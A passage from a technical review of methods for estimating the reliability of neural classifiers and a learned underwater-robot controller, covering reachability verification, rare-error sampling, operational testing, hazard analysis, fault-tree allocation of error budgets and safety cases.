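The safety score also goes up when the robot gets stuck. A training mission ends when the robot crashes, reaches the goal or gets stuck for more than 1,000 steps, and the formula counts every ending except a crash as safe. This explains why, early in the first 300 training episodes, the robot had a high safety score but rarely reached its goal. Later training made the policy succeed more often and stabilised all four scores, but it did not improve resilience or detection, because the reward did not include them.

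The Markov chain leaves out information that affects the risk. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in the same state whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it. The chain also ends each mission at random, with the same probability at every step, instead of after a realistic length of time. In an invented example where the chance of a crash is 0.1% per step and every mission lasts 1,000 steps, 37% of missions would end safely, but a chain with the same average mission length would give about 50%. For missions of 100 steps, the figures would be 90% and 91%. An assessor could check the safety score by counting crashes in the recorded trajectories.

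### Docking an underwater vehicle

The 2022 reachability study, accepted by a journal in January 2024, is closer to the cell-based model. It also uses a BlueROV2, but here a learned policy steers the robot into a docking cage. The trials took place in simulation and in a real water tank. The robot located the cage using a QR code, so the trials do not provide the missing physical test of the underwater object detector.

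The vehicle's exact position is always uncertain, so the method starts from a small box of possible states. It represents the box by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error, and passes both through the policy network. The result contains every command the policy could give from anywhere in the box. A model of the vehicle's motion turns these commands into a region containing every possible next position. Repeating this produces a strip of regions along the route. If the motion model is right and the strip never touches the cage walls, every trajectory from the box is safe.

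A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can succeed or fail. A vehicle starts within 0.05 metres of the centre line, has 0.15 metres of clearance on either side, and drifts by up to 0.02 metres per step. If the policy halves the offset at each step, the possible offset shrinks to 0.045 and then towards 0.04, so docking is safe. If the policy overcorrects, so that each offset becomes 1.2 times as large on the other side, the possible offset grows to 0.08, 0.116 and then 0.159, which exceeds the clearance, and the proof fails at the third step. Dong and colleagues observed both patterns with the real policy. From some starting regions the strip alternately widened and narrowed within limits, while from others it widened rapidly until it met the cage.

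The calculation can also widen the strip, because it rounds errors outwards. The group started from an existing tool called POLAR, which widened the strip so much that almost every starting region appeared unsafe. Many units in the network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged, so the group's improved version needs no approximation for these units when the whole interval of inputs has one sign. Average computing time per starting state fell from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds, which reduces the total for 500 states from 18 hours to 56 minutes on one processor core.

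The next step is to combine the local results. The published formula is

$$\text{Reliability} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} G_\theta(C_i)\,\big(1 - \Pr(\text{safe from } C_i)\big)$$

where $C_i$ is a region of starting states and $G_\theta(C_i)$ its weight under the operational profile. Despite its name, the sum is a probability of failure, as the paper's own definition confirms. Because the verification only answers whether a region is provably safe, each region contributes either its whole weight or nothing.

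The weights raise the same problem as in the MNIST study. The paper describes $G_\theta$ as a density and obtains the profile by starting the vehicle at random points. If the 500 tested states come from that profile, the sum again counts the frequency of common starts twice. The paper also does not explain how it scales the weights to keep the sum between 0 and 1. If the starts were drawn at random, the unweighted share of starts without a safety proof would be enough.

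Dong and colleagues compared their result with ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which follows individual trajectories and counts crashes. The reachability method gave the more pessimistic estimate, as expected, because it counts a region as unsafe even if only a few of its trajectories would hit the cage, or if none would but the calculated strip is too wide. For a safety assessor, overestimating failures is preferable to underestimating them, as most of the classifier studies did. Both methods gave low reliability estimates for the policy, which Dong and colleagues attribute to training that rewarded fast docking without regard to safety. They plot the two estimates but do not state their values.

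The guarantee also depends on a complete model of the vehicle and the water around it. The paper lists this as a limitation, along with the difficulty of scaling the method up. The estimate of the profile settled as starting points were added in batches of 50, which shows there was enough data to describe the paper's own trials, but operators may start the vehicle from quite different positions.

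The physical docking runs could not test the predicted failure rate, because the group started the vehicle only from points it had already verified as safe. This was reasonable, since the vehicle could have hit the cage if a prediction was wrong. Their software already displays a virtual cage around the tracked position of the real one, so they could remove the metal cage, leave only the QR code in place, and count how often the vehicle crosses the virtual walls when it also starts from unverified points.

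## Checks against other ways of estimating failure

Without counts of errors in operation, readers can check the published estimates only against other calculations. Dong and colleagues made two such comparisons. They checked the estimate for a clinical tool against plain random sampling, and ran two robustness tools on images their own method had assessed. Readers can also use the published test errors to compare the estimates with ordinary testing, in which people label inputs and count the mistakes.

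### A clinical tool against plain random sampling

CORONET helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Dong and colleagues describe the model they tested as a decision tree, which applies a series of threshold checks, such as whether a blood value exceeds a limit. The model takes 11 inputs and gives one of three outputs.

They first estimated the pmi for a range of norm-ball radii. It rose with the radius, as expected, because larger disturbances push more patient records across a threshold. They then drew 100,000 samples by plain Monte Carlo, choosing inputs at random and counting the errors. They report that the two methods gave equivalent estimates, and that theirs found rare errors much more easily when the radius was tiny. The article shows the results only as curves, with no number for how closely the two methods agree.

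Because the number of samples is limited, this check is weakest for rare errors, where the method should have its advantage. If the true error rate is 1%, 100,000 samples contain about 1,000 errors and determine the rate to within about 6%. If it is one in 10,000, they contain about ten errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half the observed rate to almost twice it. If it is one in 100,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

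Agreement between the two estimates is also evidence only that the sampling is accurate. The comparison covers different radii, so the Monte Carlo samples presumably came from the same norm balls and used the same labels and weights. A wrong label or weight would then shift both estimates equally without making them disagree.

The labels are a particular concern for a clinical tool because two patients with the same 11 values can have different outcomes. If 20% of patients with a certain record deteriorate, no single label is correct for every patient with that record. The assumption of r-separation therefore fails if the correct label is the patient's outcome. It could hold if the correct label is a recommendation that follows from the record, but the article does not define the three labels.

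For a decision tree, an assessor could replace the sampling with an exact calculation. Each path through the tree ends in a box-shaped region of the input space where the output is constant. For a ball with centre $c$ and radius $\epsilon$, the error rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_{B\ \text{wrong}} \; \prod_{j=1}^{11} \frac{\text{length of } [c_j-\epsilon,\, c_j+\epsilon] \text{ inside } B_j}{2\epsilon}$$

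where the sum runs over the boxes $B$ with a wrong output and $B_j$ is the range of input $j$ in that box. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and an error requires two inputs to cross thresholds that are each 0.09 away. The error then occupies $(0.01/0.2)^2$, or 0.25%, of the ball. This works equally well for errors too rare for Monte Carlo.

The exact calculation would also avoid a technical difficulty with multilevel splitting, which needs a score that rises gradually towards an error. Webb and colleagues note that the theory behind the method assumes a continuous distribution of scores, but a tree's score changes only in jumps. If all the starting points fall into the same box, they have the same score, and the algorithm cannot rank them by how close they are to an error. Dong and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this.

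### The same images under DeepFool and AI2

The second comparison uses two tools that test a network around a single image. DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's classification. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image, takes a step towards it, and repeats this until the classification changes.

AI2 tries to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a given distance of the original. It tracks this ball of inputs through the network as a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the shape stays within one class, the proof succeeds. If it extends into another class, the ball may contain an error or the shape may be too wide, so the tool returns "unverified".

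Dong and colleagues applied both tools and their own estimate to one test image from each collection.

| Network | Ball radius | Cell error rate | Smallest change found by DeepFool | AI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.3 | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.3151 | Unverified |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.7912 | Unverified |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 | Unverified |
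| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.2145 | Unverified |

AI2's proof failed both for a ball in which 42% of random inputs cause an error and for balls in which almost none do. A successful proof would have been stronger evidence than any sample, but a failed one does not help an assessor choose between these networks. Dong and colleagues did not run AI2 on the full sets of balls because it would have taken too much computation.

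DeepFool was fast enough to run on all 70,000 MNIST and 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training raised the average smallest change needed to alter the network's answer from 0.1979 to 0.5141 for MNIST and from 0.0318 to 0.3368 for CIFAR-10. It also lowered the estimated pmi in both cases, so the adversarially trained networks are better by both measures. This is weak support for the pmi as a measure of errors in use, because both measures depend on how the network responds to small changes in pixels. DeepFool also starts from the network's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so its results could not show that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified almost twice as many new photographs.

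The two kinds of measure give very different results on MNIST. The average smallest change that causes an error is 0.1979, so at least a third of the balls of radius 0.3 must contain an error, since otherwise the average would be higher. Yet the estimated pmi is below one in 2,000, because random noise would almost never hit some errors that a deliberate search can find. Webb and colleagues recommend looking at the closest error when an adversary chooses the inputs, and at the proportion of errors when inputs arise by chance. For a robot that reads traffic signs, the proportion of errors is relevant to camera noise, and the distance to the closest error is relevant to deliberate tampering.

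DeepFool's distances are only upper limits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no image needs a larger change to get a different label unless the network gives grey the same label. The reported values of 0.7912 and 0.5141 exceed 0.5, which suggests that DeepFool missed closer errors or used another measure of distance, such as its usual Euclidean distance. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that its solutions may not be the smallest. The estimate of one third holds in either case, because the true pixel-wise distance can only be smaller than the reported one.

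### Error rates too small to confirm

Direct sampling cannot confirm an error rate of $10^{-22}$. Webb and colleagues needed about twenty minutes to draw five billion plain samples from a small MNIST network. At that speed, finding the first error would take about 13,000 years on average in the normally trained MNIST network's ball and about 39 million years in the adversarially trained network's ball.

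Confidence in such values has to come from testing multilevel splitting on more common errors. Webb and colleagues tried it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They tested 500 properties, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion plain samples missed the eight rarest. Its estimate was also zero for all 328 properties that no input can violate. A typical run took three seconds instead of three minutes.

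The estimates agreed in size with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was reliable, which in these tests meant rates above about one in three million. Formal verification confirms that rarer violations exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The estimates for images also needed more random moves per point as errors became rarer, so an assessor who relies on a very small estimate should repeat the run with more moves and check that the result stays the same.

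The two smallest values in the table may be the algorithm's lower limit rather than measurements. They come from different networks and image datasets but are almost identical, and both are within 0.5% of $e^{-50}$, or 1.929 × 10⁻²². The algorithm works with logarithms and stops at a preset minimum, which Webb and colleagues set to $e^{-250}$ in one experiment. If Dong and colleagues used $e^{-50}$, the two values show only that each error rate is below about 2 × 10⁻²² and could be zero. Their public code should show which minimum they used.

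The difference hardly matters for the pmi, because a ball with an error rate of $10^{-9}$ adds practically as little to the total as one with $10^{-22}$. The total depends on the balls with high error rates, and direct sampling can check those with few inputs. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, 1,000 random inputs would be enough to estimate the rate of 0.4177 to within about three percentage points.

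An assessor could check a whole pmi in the same way, by drawing a ball with probability proportional to its weight, taking one random input from it, and comparing the network's answer with the ball's label. A million repetitions would estimate a pmi of 0.000474 to within about 9%, and would take less than a second at the speed of Webb and colleagues' network. This would test the sampling and the sum, but not the labels or weights. Because this sampling is so fast, multilevel splitting is only necessary when the total pmi is very small or the assessor wants a separate value for each ball. Dong and colleagues report this kind of check for CORONET but not for the image networks.

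### What direct testing requires

Ordinary testing avoids cells and density estimates altogether. The normally trained MNIST network misclassified 2.35% of 10,000 test images, and the usual 95% interval for its error rate is

$$0.0235 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.0235 \times 0.9765}{10{,}000}} = 0.0235 \pm 0.0030$$

or about 0.021 to 0.026, far above the estimated pmi of 0.000474.

We can also calculate how many tests it would take to support a claim as strong as that pmi. If a classifier's true error rate is $p$, the probability that it gets $n$ independent inputs right is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p_0$, an assessor needs enough error-free tests that a classifier with rate $p_0$ would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

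$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

For $p_0 = 0.000474$, this gives 6,319 tests. The assessor needs about 10,000 tests if the classifier makes one error, and about 13,300 if it makes two. The MNIST test set would therefore have been large enough to support the claim for a network that made at most one error. The claim fails because the real network made about 235.

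Direct tests are nevertheless hard for the developer to pass, which is a good reason to look for additional evidence. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.0001, well below the bound, would get through 6,319 tests without an error only 53% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need an error rate of about eight in a million, almost 60 times lower than the claimed bound.

The calculation also depends on several conditions, which Zhao (2026) sets out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* for a safety function that acts on demand. The inputs must be independent draws from the operational profile, the system and its settings must stay the same, and the procedure for recognising failures must be accurate. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

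This warning also applies to norm balls. A million noisy copies of 10,000 digits are still only 10,000 draws from the profile. They show how the network behaves near those digits but add no evidence about kinds of handwriting missing from the set. Images recorded in operation already contain camera noise in its real proportions, so direct tests account for it.

### Choosing which images to label

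For many systems, labelling is the most laborious part of direct testing, because a robot can easily record 100,000 images but a person has to check each one. Software engineers developed operational sampling to get a reliable estimate from fewer labels. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) chooses a small sample in which the network's internal representations of the images have nearly the same distribution as in the whole collection. Such a sample is less likely than a random one to contain too many hard images by chance, so the estimate is more precise.

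Labelling a sample that imitates the collection becomes inefficient when the network is very accurate. As *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out, people then spend most of their effort labelling images the network got right. At an error rate of 0.000474, they would label about 2,100 images for each error they found.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, deliberately look for likely errors and correct the estimate for this. Their method, DeepEST, uses auxiliary information about each image to decide which ones to label next. They tested four variants on four networks and three datasets. All four variants gave accurate estimates compared with existing sampling methods, and generally exposed many more errors.

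An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose a robot has recorded 100,000 images. The network is unsure about 5,000 of them and misclassifies 20% of these. It is confident about the other 95,000 and misclassifies 0.1%. The true error rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.001 = 0.01095$$

A plain random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 11 errors and give a standard error of 0.0033. If the assessor instead labels 500 images from each group and weights the two results by 0.05 and 0.95, the standard error falls to 0.0016. Plain sampling would need about four times as many labels to reach the same precision. The weighted sample would also contain about 100 errors, which developers can use to improve the network.

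The weights in this example correct for the assessor deliberately picking too many hard images. The density weights in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 estimates had no such imbalance to correct.

*DeepSample*, a later study by the same researchers (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), compares five new sampling techniques with three existing ones. It also covers networks that predict a number instead of a class. The aim is to show testers which technique suits which conditions.

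Dong and colleagues say their model differs from the 2019 and 2021 methods in using robustness evidence. They do not report running either method on their own data. MNIST would suit such a comparison because every image has a label. Researchers could hide all but 500 of the test labels, apply each method, and see which estimate comes closest to the known error rate of 0.0235.

### Prior knowledge and missing detail in vehicle logs

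Assessors can also reduce the number of tests they need by combining test results with what they already know. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, they have to express this knowledge as a complete probability distribution, which is difficult to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements that they can defend, and gives the least favourable result across all distributions consistent with those statements.

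Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any operation, that a classifier's error rate is at most 0.0001. After $n$ inputs without an error, the lowest confidence that the rate is below 0.000474 is

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.000474)^n}$$

In this worst case, good classifiers are only just as good as the assessor believes, and bad ones only just miss the bound. Confidence reaches 95% after about 2,000 inputs, compared with 6,319 without prior knowledge. The 2020 paper that introduced the idea of the cell-based model used the model's bound as prior knowledge in this kind of calculation. But if the prior knowledge is wrong, testing on fewer inputs is unjustified. Testing would soon reveal a badly wrong belief, since a classifier with an error rate of 0.0235 makes its first error after 43 inputs on average.

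Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend this approach to logs that record failures but not their type. Their example is an automated vehicle's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A false alarm may cause unnecessary braking, while a missed alarm may cause a crash. They find that logs that don't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

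A simplified calculation with two possible monitors shows how missing detail can mislead. On average, both raise five false alarms per 50,000 decisions, but monitor A misses one hazard per million decisions and monitor B misses one per 10,000. The log of 50,000 decisions has two false alarms and two missed hazards, the same counts as in Salako and Muhammad's illustration.

| What the log records | Which monitor it supports |
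|---|---|
| Four failures of unknown type | A, by a factor of 9 |
| Two false alarms and two missed hazards | B, by a factor of 71 |

Four failures are closer to the five expected from monitor A, the safer one, than to the ten expected from monitor B. But two missed hazards would be very surprising for monitor A. Combining all misclassifications into one pmi, as in the Siemens challenge, obscures the same kind of difference.

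Salako and Muhammad also explain why labels are hard to obtain for a working vehicle. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, this does not prove that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the simulation they use. The paper treats these labels as correct.

Their approach divides operation into slices, such as dry urban roads by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version. A slice can contain thousands of decisions with known outcomes, so the assessor does not have to guess labels for empty cells. However, a slice gives only an average and cannot show which small changes to an input would cause an error. The study does not test the cell-based model. It is also not fully independent of the model's developers, since Salako had previously published with Zhao on the reliability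 of autonomous vehicles.

### From cells to kinds of task

Work on language models has kept the operational profile but replaced the cells with kinds of task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides use into domains, such as law and coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. It estimates a failure probability for each subdomain and weights it by how often users bring that kind of task. Test results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for others in the same domain. The method, HIP-LLM, gives a range of results for a range of prior beliefs and assumes that each task starts in a new session. Zhao, one of the original developers, is a co-author.

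*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Hull, Bilkent and Leeds, builds on HIP-LLM but not on the cell-based model itself. It studies a program in which three language models extract hazard statements for chemicals and vote on the result. The models' separate results gave a predicted failure probability of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote, and the observed votes gave 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but both come from the same runs, so the researchers call the comparison a consistency check, not a prediction on new data. The 267 usable calls also covered only nine substances, which makes the ranges narrower than the evidence justifies.

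Part of the original idea may be reused, in another form, for language models. A language model can answer a question correctly and then fail when the user rewords it, much as a classifier can fail when a few pixels change. Zhao proposes measuring how often such changes cause failures within a single task and including the result in the reliability estimate. He presents this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated the complete method.

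## From vehicle hazards to a required error rate for the classifier

Before launching a vehicle, an operator needs to know both the detector's pmi and the highest acceptable pmi, which depends on the rest of the vehicle. A pmi of 0.003 might be low enough if a second sensor catches most of the detector's mistakes, but far too high if nothing does. In its challenge, Siemens suggested $10^{-3}$ as a general figure for safety-related applications, without deriving it from an analysis of a particular system.

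Dong and colleagues describe how to derive a required error rate for a specific system, and they tried the procedure on the simulated underwater vehicle. They start from an outcome that must not happen on a mission and work out how a wrong label could cause it. They then divide the tolerable probability of that outcome among the components that contribute to it. For the vehicle, they did the analysis in words and diagrams, without numbers.

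### A wrong value on its way to the path planner

Dong and colleagues start from a list of what different people want from a mission. They say the owner of a wind farm cares most about the turbines and cables, the inspection company also worries about its vehicle and its service, and a regulator may look first at harm to the environment. One resulting property is that the vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every asset it has recognised.

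The group used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to find out how a mission could violate such a property. In a HAZOP, a team of specialists divides the system into parts and combines each attribute of a part with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" or "wrong". In a chemical plant, for example, the team would combine "more" with "pressure" and ask what happens if the pressure rises too far. The team records possible causes, consequences and mitigations for each such deviation. The guide words make the search systematic, but the result still depends on what the team knows.

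*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the HAZOP of the vehicle at three levels: the vehicle as a whole, the development of its neural network, and the network's internal layers. This makes it possible to trace a problem at sea back to an error made during development. For example, a person who mislabels training images lowers the network's accuracy, which can later make the vehicle misclassify an object.

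Dong and colleagues reproduce the small part of this analysis that covers the data passed from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning.

| Column of the HAZOP table | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | The data have a wrong value |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation; unsafe distance to assets; collision with assets; failed inspection |
| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance; a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects; keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain |

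Acoustic guidance would give the vehicle a second way to perceive its surroundings, one that could still work when the camera or the detector fails because it uses a different sensor. Keeping a larger distance when uncertain protects less well against wrong labels. It works only if the vehicle detects its own uncertainty, which it would not do if the network confidently labeled a gas tank as something else.

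The minimum classifier reliability is a requirement on the detector. It limits how often the detector mislabels an input, but it does not protect the vehicle once a label is wrong. An estimated pmi would have to meet this requirement.

The published extract also lists "too late" and "no value" as deviations of the same data flow, but leaves their rows blank. Late and missing detections would each need a share of the tolerable risk separate from the one for wrong labels.

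### One path of a fault tree

A HAZOP table is hard to turn directly into a calculation, because one deviation can have several causes and consequences, and the table does not show how events follow one another. Dong and colleagues therefore first write out a hazard scenario, a chain of events from one cause to one consequence. Their example starts with the misclassification of an asset, passes through three intermediate events and ends when the vehicle no longer keeps a safe distance.

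A fault tree combines many such chains in one diagram. The unwanted outcome, called the top event, is at the top, and failures of single components, called basic events, are at the bottom, with logic gates connecting them. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means all of them must happen. In the group's tree for the loss of safe distance, the chain from the example forms one path from bottom to top. The article shows only part of the tree, with clouds marking the omitted branches.

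If the events are independent, an engineer multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, small probabilities roughly add up. The calculation can run upwards, from known component failure probabilities to the probability of the top event, or downwards, from a tolerable probability of the top event to what each component may contribute.

Working down the tree gives many possible answers, since a better backup can make up for a worse detector. Dong and colleagues suggest trying different combinations and choosing the most practical one, with further rounds of retraining if the detector falls short. They do not discuss the risk that, unless the operator fixes the tolerable probability in advance, a developer could keep adjusting the other entries in the tree until the existing detector passes.

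### An allocation with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the operator tolerates a loss of safe distance in one mission in 1,000, and other causes, such as thruster faults and position errors, already account for 0.0006. This leaves 0.0004 for the path that begins with a wrong label. The vehicle also has an acoustic backup, so it gets too close along this path only if the detector mislabels at least one asset and the backup fails during the same mission. These two events meet at an AND gate. If the backup fails in 2% of missions, independently of the detector, then

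$$P(\text{mislabelling}) \times 0.02 \le 0.0004 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{mislabelling}) \le 0.02$$

The detector may therefore mislabel an asset in one mission in 50. To turn this into a pmi, the engineer has to know how many images count per mission. With six assets, one image of each and independent errors,

$$1 - (1 - \text{pmi})^6 \le 0.02 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{pmi} \le 0.0034$$

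or about one error in 300 images. By the formula for error-free tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 890 independent encounters with assets, or roughly 150 missions, without a single wrong label.

Without the backup, the detector would be allowed to mislabel an asset in at most 0.04% of missions. The required pmi would fall to 0.000067, or one error in 15,000 images, and the required number of error-free encounters would rise to about 45,000. A backup that failed in 1% of missions instead of 2% would allow about twice the original pmi. An engineer can compare the cost of these options with the cost of improving the network.

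The conversion from missions to images can affect the required pmi as much as the gate does. If the camera takes 100 images of each asset and one wrong label is enough to send the vehicle too close, the required pmi could be up to 100 times lower. It could be higher than in the example if the path planner waits until several images agree.

Only some wrong labels are dangerous. A vehicle that mistakes a gas tank for its docking cage might try to dock with it, but one that mistakes a pipe for an oil barrel might only spoil the inspection record. Dong and colleagues say an assessor should count only the misclassifications that affect safety. If those made up a quarter of all errors, the limit on the overall pmi in the example would rise to about 0.013. But the assessor would need evidence for that share, and the vehicle study does not separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. It also averages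 over all six objects, although the HAZOP calls for a minimum reliability for critical objects.

### When the detector and its backup fail together

The example assumes that the backup fails no more often when the detector is wrong than at other times. In general, the probability at the AND gate is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{mislabelling}) \times P(\text{backup fails} \mid \text{mislabelling})$$

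and the second factor can be much higher than the backup's average failure rate. Rough water, for instance, can stir up sediment in front of the camera and carry air bubbles that disturb a sonar. Suppose that 5% of missions take place in rough water and that the two failures are independent within each condition.

| Invented probability per mission | Calm water (95% of missions) | Rough water (5% of missions) | All missions |
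|---|---|---|---|
| Detector mislabels an asset | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Backup fails | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0.0441 | 0.0023 |

Each component still fails in 2% of missions on average, but the two fail together in 0.23% of missions, almost six times the 0.04% calculated by assuming independence. With the other causes included, the vehicle would lose its safe distance in 0.29% of missions, nearly three times the tolerable rate. If the backup stays the same, the detector would have to make just over a sixth as many errors in both conditions to compensate, which lowers the required pmi from 0.0034 to about 0.0006.

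For this calculation, the assessor needs separate pmi values for calm and rough water, and has to know how common each condition is. Measuring joint failures directly at sea would be slow, because a detector that mislabels an asset in one mission in 50 will do so in only about 20 of 1,000 missions, and only those missions show whether the backup tends to fail at the same time. A simulator could run the missions quickly, but the result would depend on how realistically it models the effect of rough water on both sensors.

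### How much risk to accept

The required pmi in the example depends directly on the tolerable rate of one mission in 1,000, which has to come from outside the fault tree. Dong and colleagues argue that existing safety standards cannot be applied to systems with learned components, and that revisions are still under way. They list four principles that regulators use elsewhere:

- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)**, from UK law, requires those responsible to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonable given the cost and effort of reducing it further.
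- **Globally at least equivalent (GALE)**, from French railway law, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- **Substantial equivalence**, which the US Food and Drug Administration applies to medical devices, requires the maker to show that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market.
- **Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** requires that a new system does not significantly increase the risk to the group of people with the lowest natural death rate.

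None of these principles gives a number for an inspection vehicle without more information. ALARP requires comparing the costs and benefits of each possible safeguard, while GALE and substantial equivalence require an existing system with a known safety record. MEM seems the least suitable, because it concerns human deaths and an uncrewed vehicle mainly endangers equipment.

The group based its safety case on templates from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote at Adelard, a London safety consultancy. Dstl funded both the templates and the underwater project. Their co-author Philippa Ryan later worked on the vehicle's HAZOP. Under the templates, a set of safety requirements is valid if it makes the risk both tolerable and ALARP. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that society may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system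 than from a traditional one.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the difficulty of converting between the two kinds of number. Safety engineers usually state likelihoods over a period of operation, whereas developers of neural networks measure performance on a set of test data. As an example of a conventional category, they mention that "remote" might mean a probability of $10^{-5}$ over one year. Suppose an operator adopted this limit for the loss of safe distance and ran 500 missions a year. Even if the whole allowance went to the path with the wrong label, with the same independent backup and six images per mission, the required pmi would be

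$$\frac{10^{-5}}{500 \times 0.02 \times 6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

This is about 20,000 times stricter than the 0.0034 in the first calculation. An assessor would need some 18 million error-free encounters to demonstrate it directly, compared with hundreds for the first target, so an operator cannot tell how much testing the detector needs without knowing which target applies.

### The target that nobody set

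Dong and colleagues favour comparing their vehicle with people. Before companies use autonomous vehicles for inspections, human divers or operators of remotely controlled robots presumably do the work, and their average performance could serve as the benchmark. Researchers have similarly considered requiring self-driving cars to be as safe as human drivers or a hundred times safer, and the civil aircraft industry based its targets on historical accident rates that people had come to accept.

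Dong and colleagues did not have the data for such a comparison. They note that a lack of records on divers and operators could prevent it, and urge manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting these data. They set no tolerable probability for the loss of safe distance in the vehicle study. Their safety argument refers to a required bound on the pmi, $P_{req}$, but they give it no value either, so they never compared the detector's estimated pmi with a requirement.

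Collecting the data would take time. If human operators come too close to an asset in one mission in 1,000, estimating that rate to within roughly a third takes about 10,000 missions, enough to observe about ten such events. Companies could learn something sooner by recording the closest approach on every mission instead of only the violations. The comparison would also have to cover similar assets, currents and visibility, since people may keep the most difficult inspections for themselves.

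The group's other hazard analyses of the vehicle have the same gap. The 2022 paper by Qi and colleagues says developers should mitigate hazards by keeping the classifier's accuracy or reliability for critical objects above "X", but does not give X a value. It also sketches a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to connect attacks on the neural network with their causes and mitigations. Its probabilities are only illustrative, and the paper describes using such networks in practice as an open problem.

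The group later analysed the vehicle with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. A HAZOP looks for deviations in each part of a system, whereas STPA looks for commands or other control actions that are unsafe because they are missing, wrong, badly timed, too long or too short. It can find accidents in which every component works as designed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 29 papers that applied the method to systems with learned components. Nearly all of these papers examined only the system in operation. The group's extension, DeepSTPA, also covers data preparation, training and evaluation, as well as individual layers of the network.

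For the BlueROV2, the analysis starts from damage to the vehicle and to underwater assets. One unsafe action is training the detector on wrongly labelled images, so the requirement is to check the labels. Another is setting the overlap threshold too high in the step that removes duplicate boxes around the same object. Redundant boxes then remain, so the requirement is to set a validated threshold, typically 0.5.

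These are useful instructions for developers, and it is easier to verify that someone has checked the labels than that a pmi is below one in 300. But the paper does not measure how much following any of them reduces the error rate, so they cannot replace a numerical requirement in the fault tree. Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than ordinary STPA because its analysis is more comprehensive, but they do not test whether it makes the vehicle safer.

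An operator without a justified target or a reliable pmi can still make the vehicle depend less on the detector. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when a learned component's failure rate is hard to quantify, operators assume the worst case if necessary and gain experience through a limited first deployment. In the invented example, the worst case is a detector that mislabels an asset on every mission. The backup would then have to keep the vehicle at a safe distance on its own, failing in at most 0.04% of missions instead of 2%. If engineers can build and test such a backup, the risk of losing safe distance no longer depends on the detector's pmi, although the risk of a failed inspection still does.

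## Placing the estimate in a safety argument

An engineer whose estimated error rate is below the required rate still has to explain to a regulator why this makes the vehicle safe enough. Developers give this explanation in a safety case. Dong and colleagues wrote theirs as a template that other developers can adapt. It starts with a claim about the whole system and leads down to the estimated pmi and the assumptions behind it.

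### Claims, arguments and evidence

The template uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation. A claim is a statement about the system or one of its parts, evidence is factual material such as a test record, and an argument is the reasoning that links the two. The claim "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to confirm, so developers break it into narrower sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. A claim without justification counts as an assumption. Engineers usually draw the result as a tree with the main claim at the top.

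Dong and colleagues extend templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, who build arguments from five kinds of step, called blocks. The blocks came from an analysis of real safety cases. The table shows them applied to a supermarket checkout that recognises fruit.

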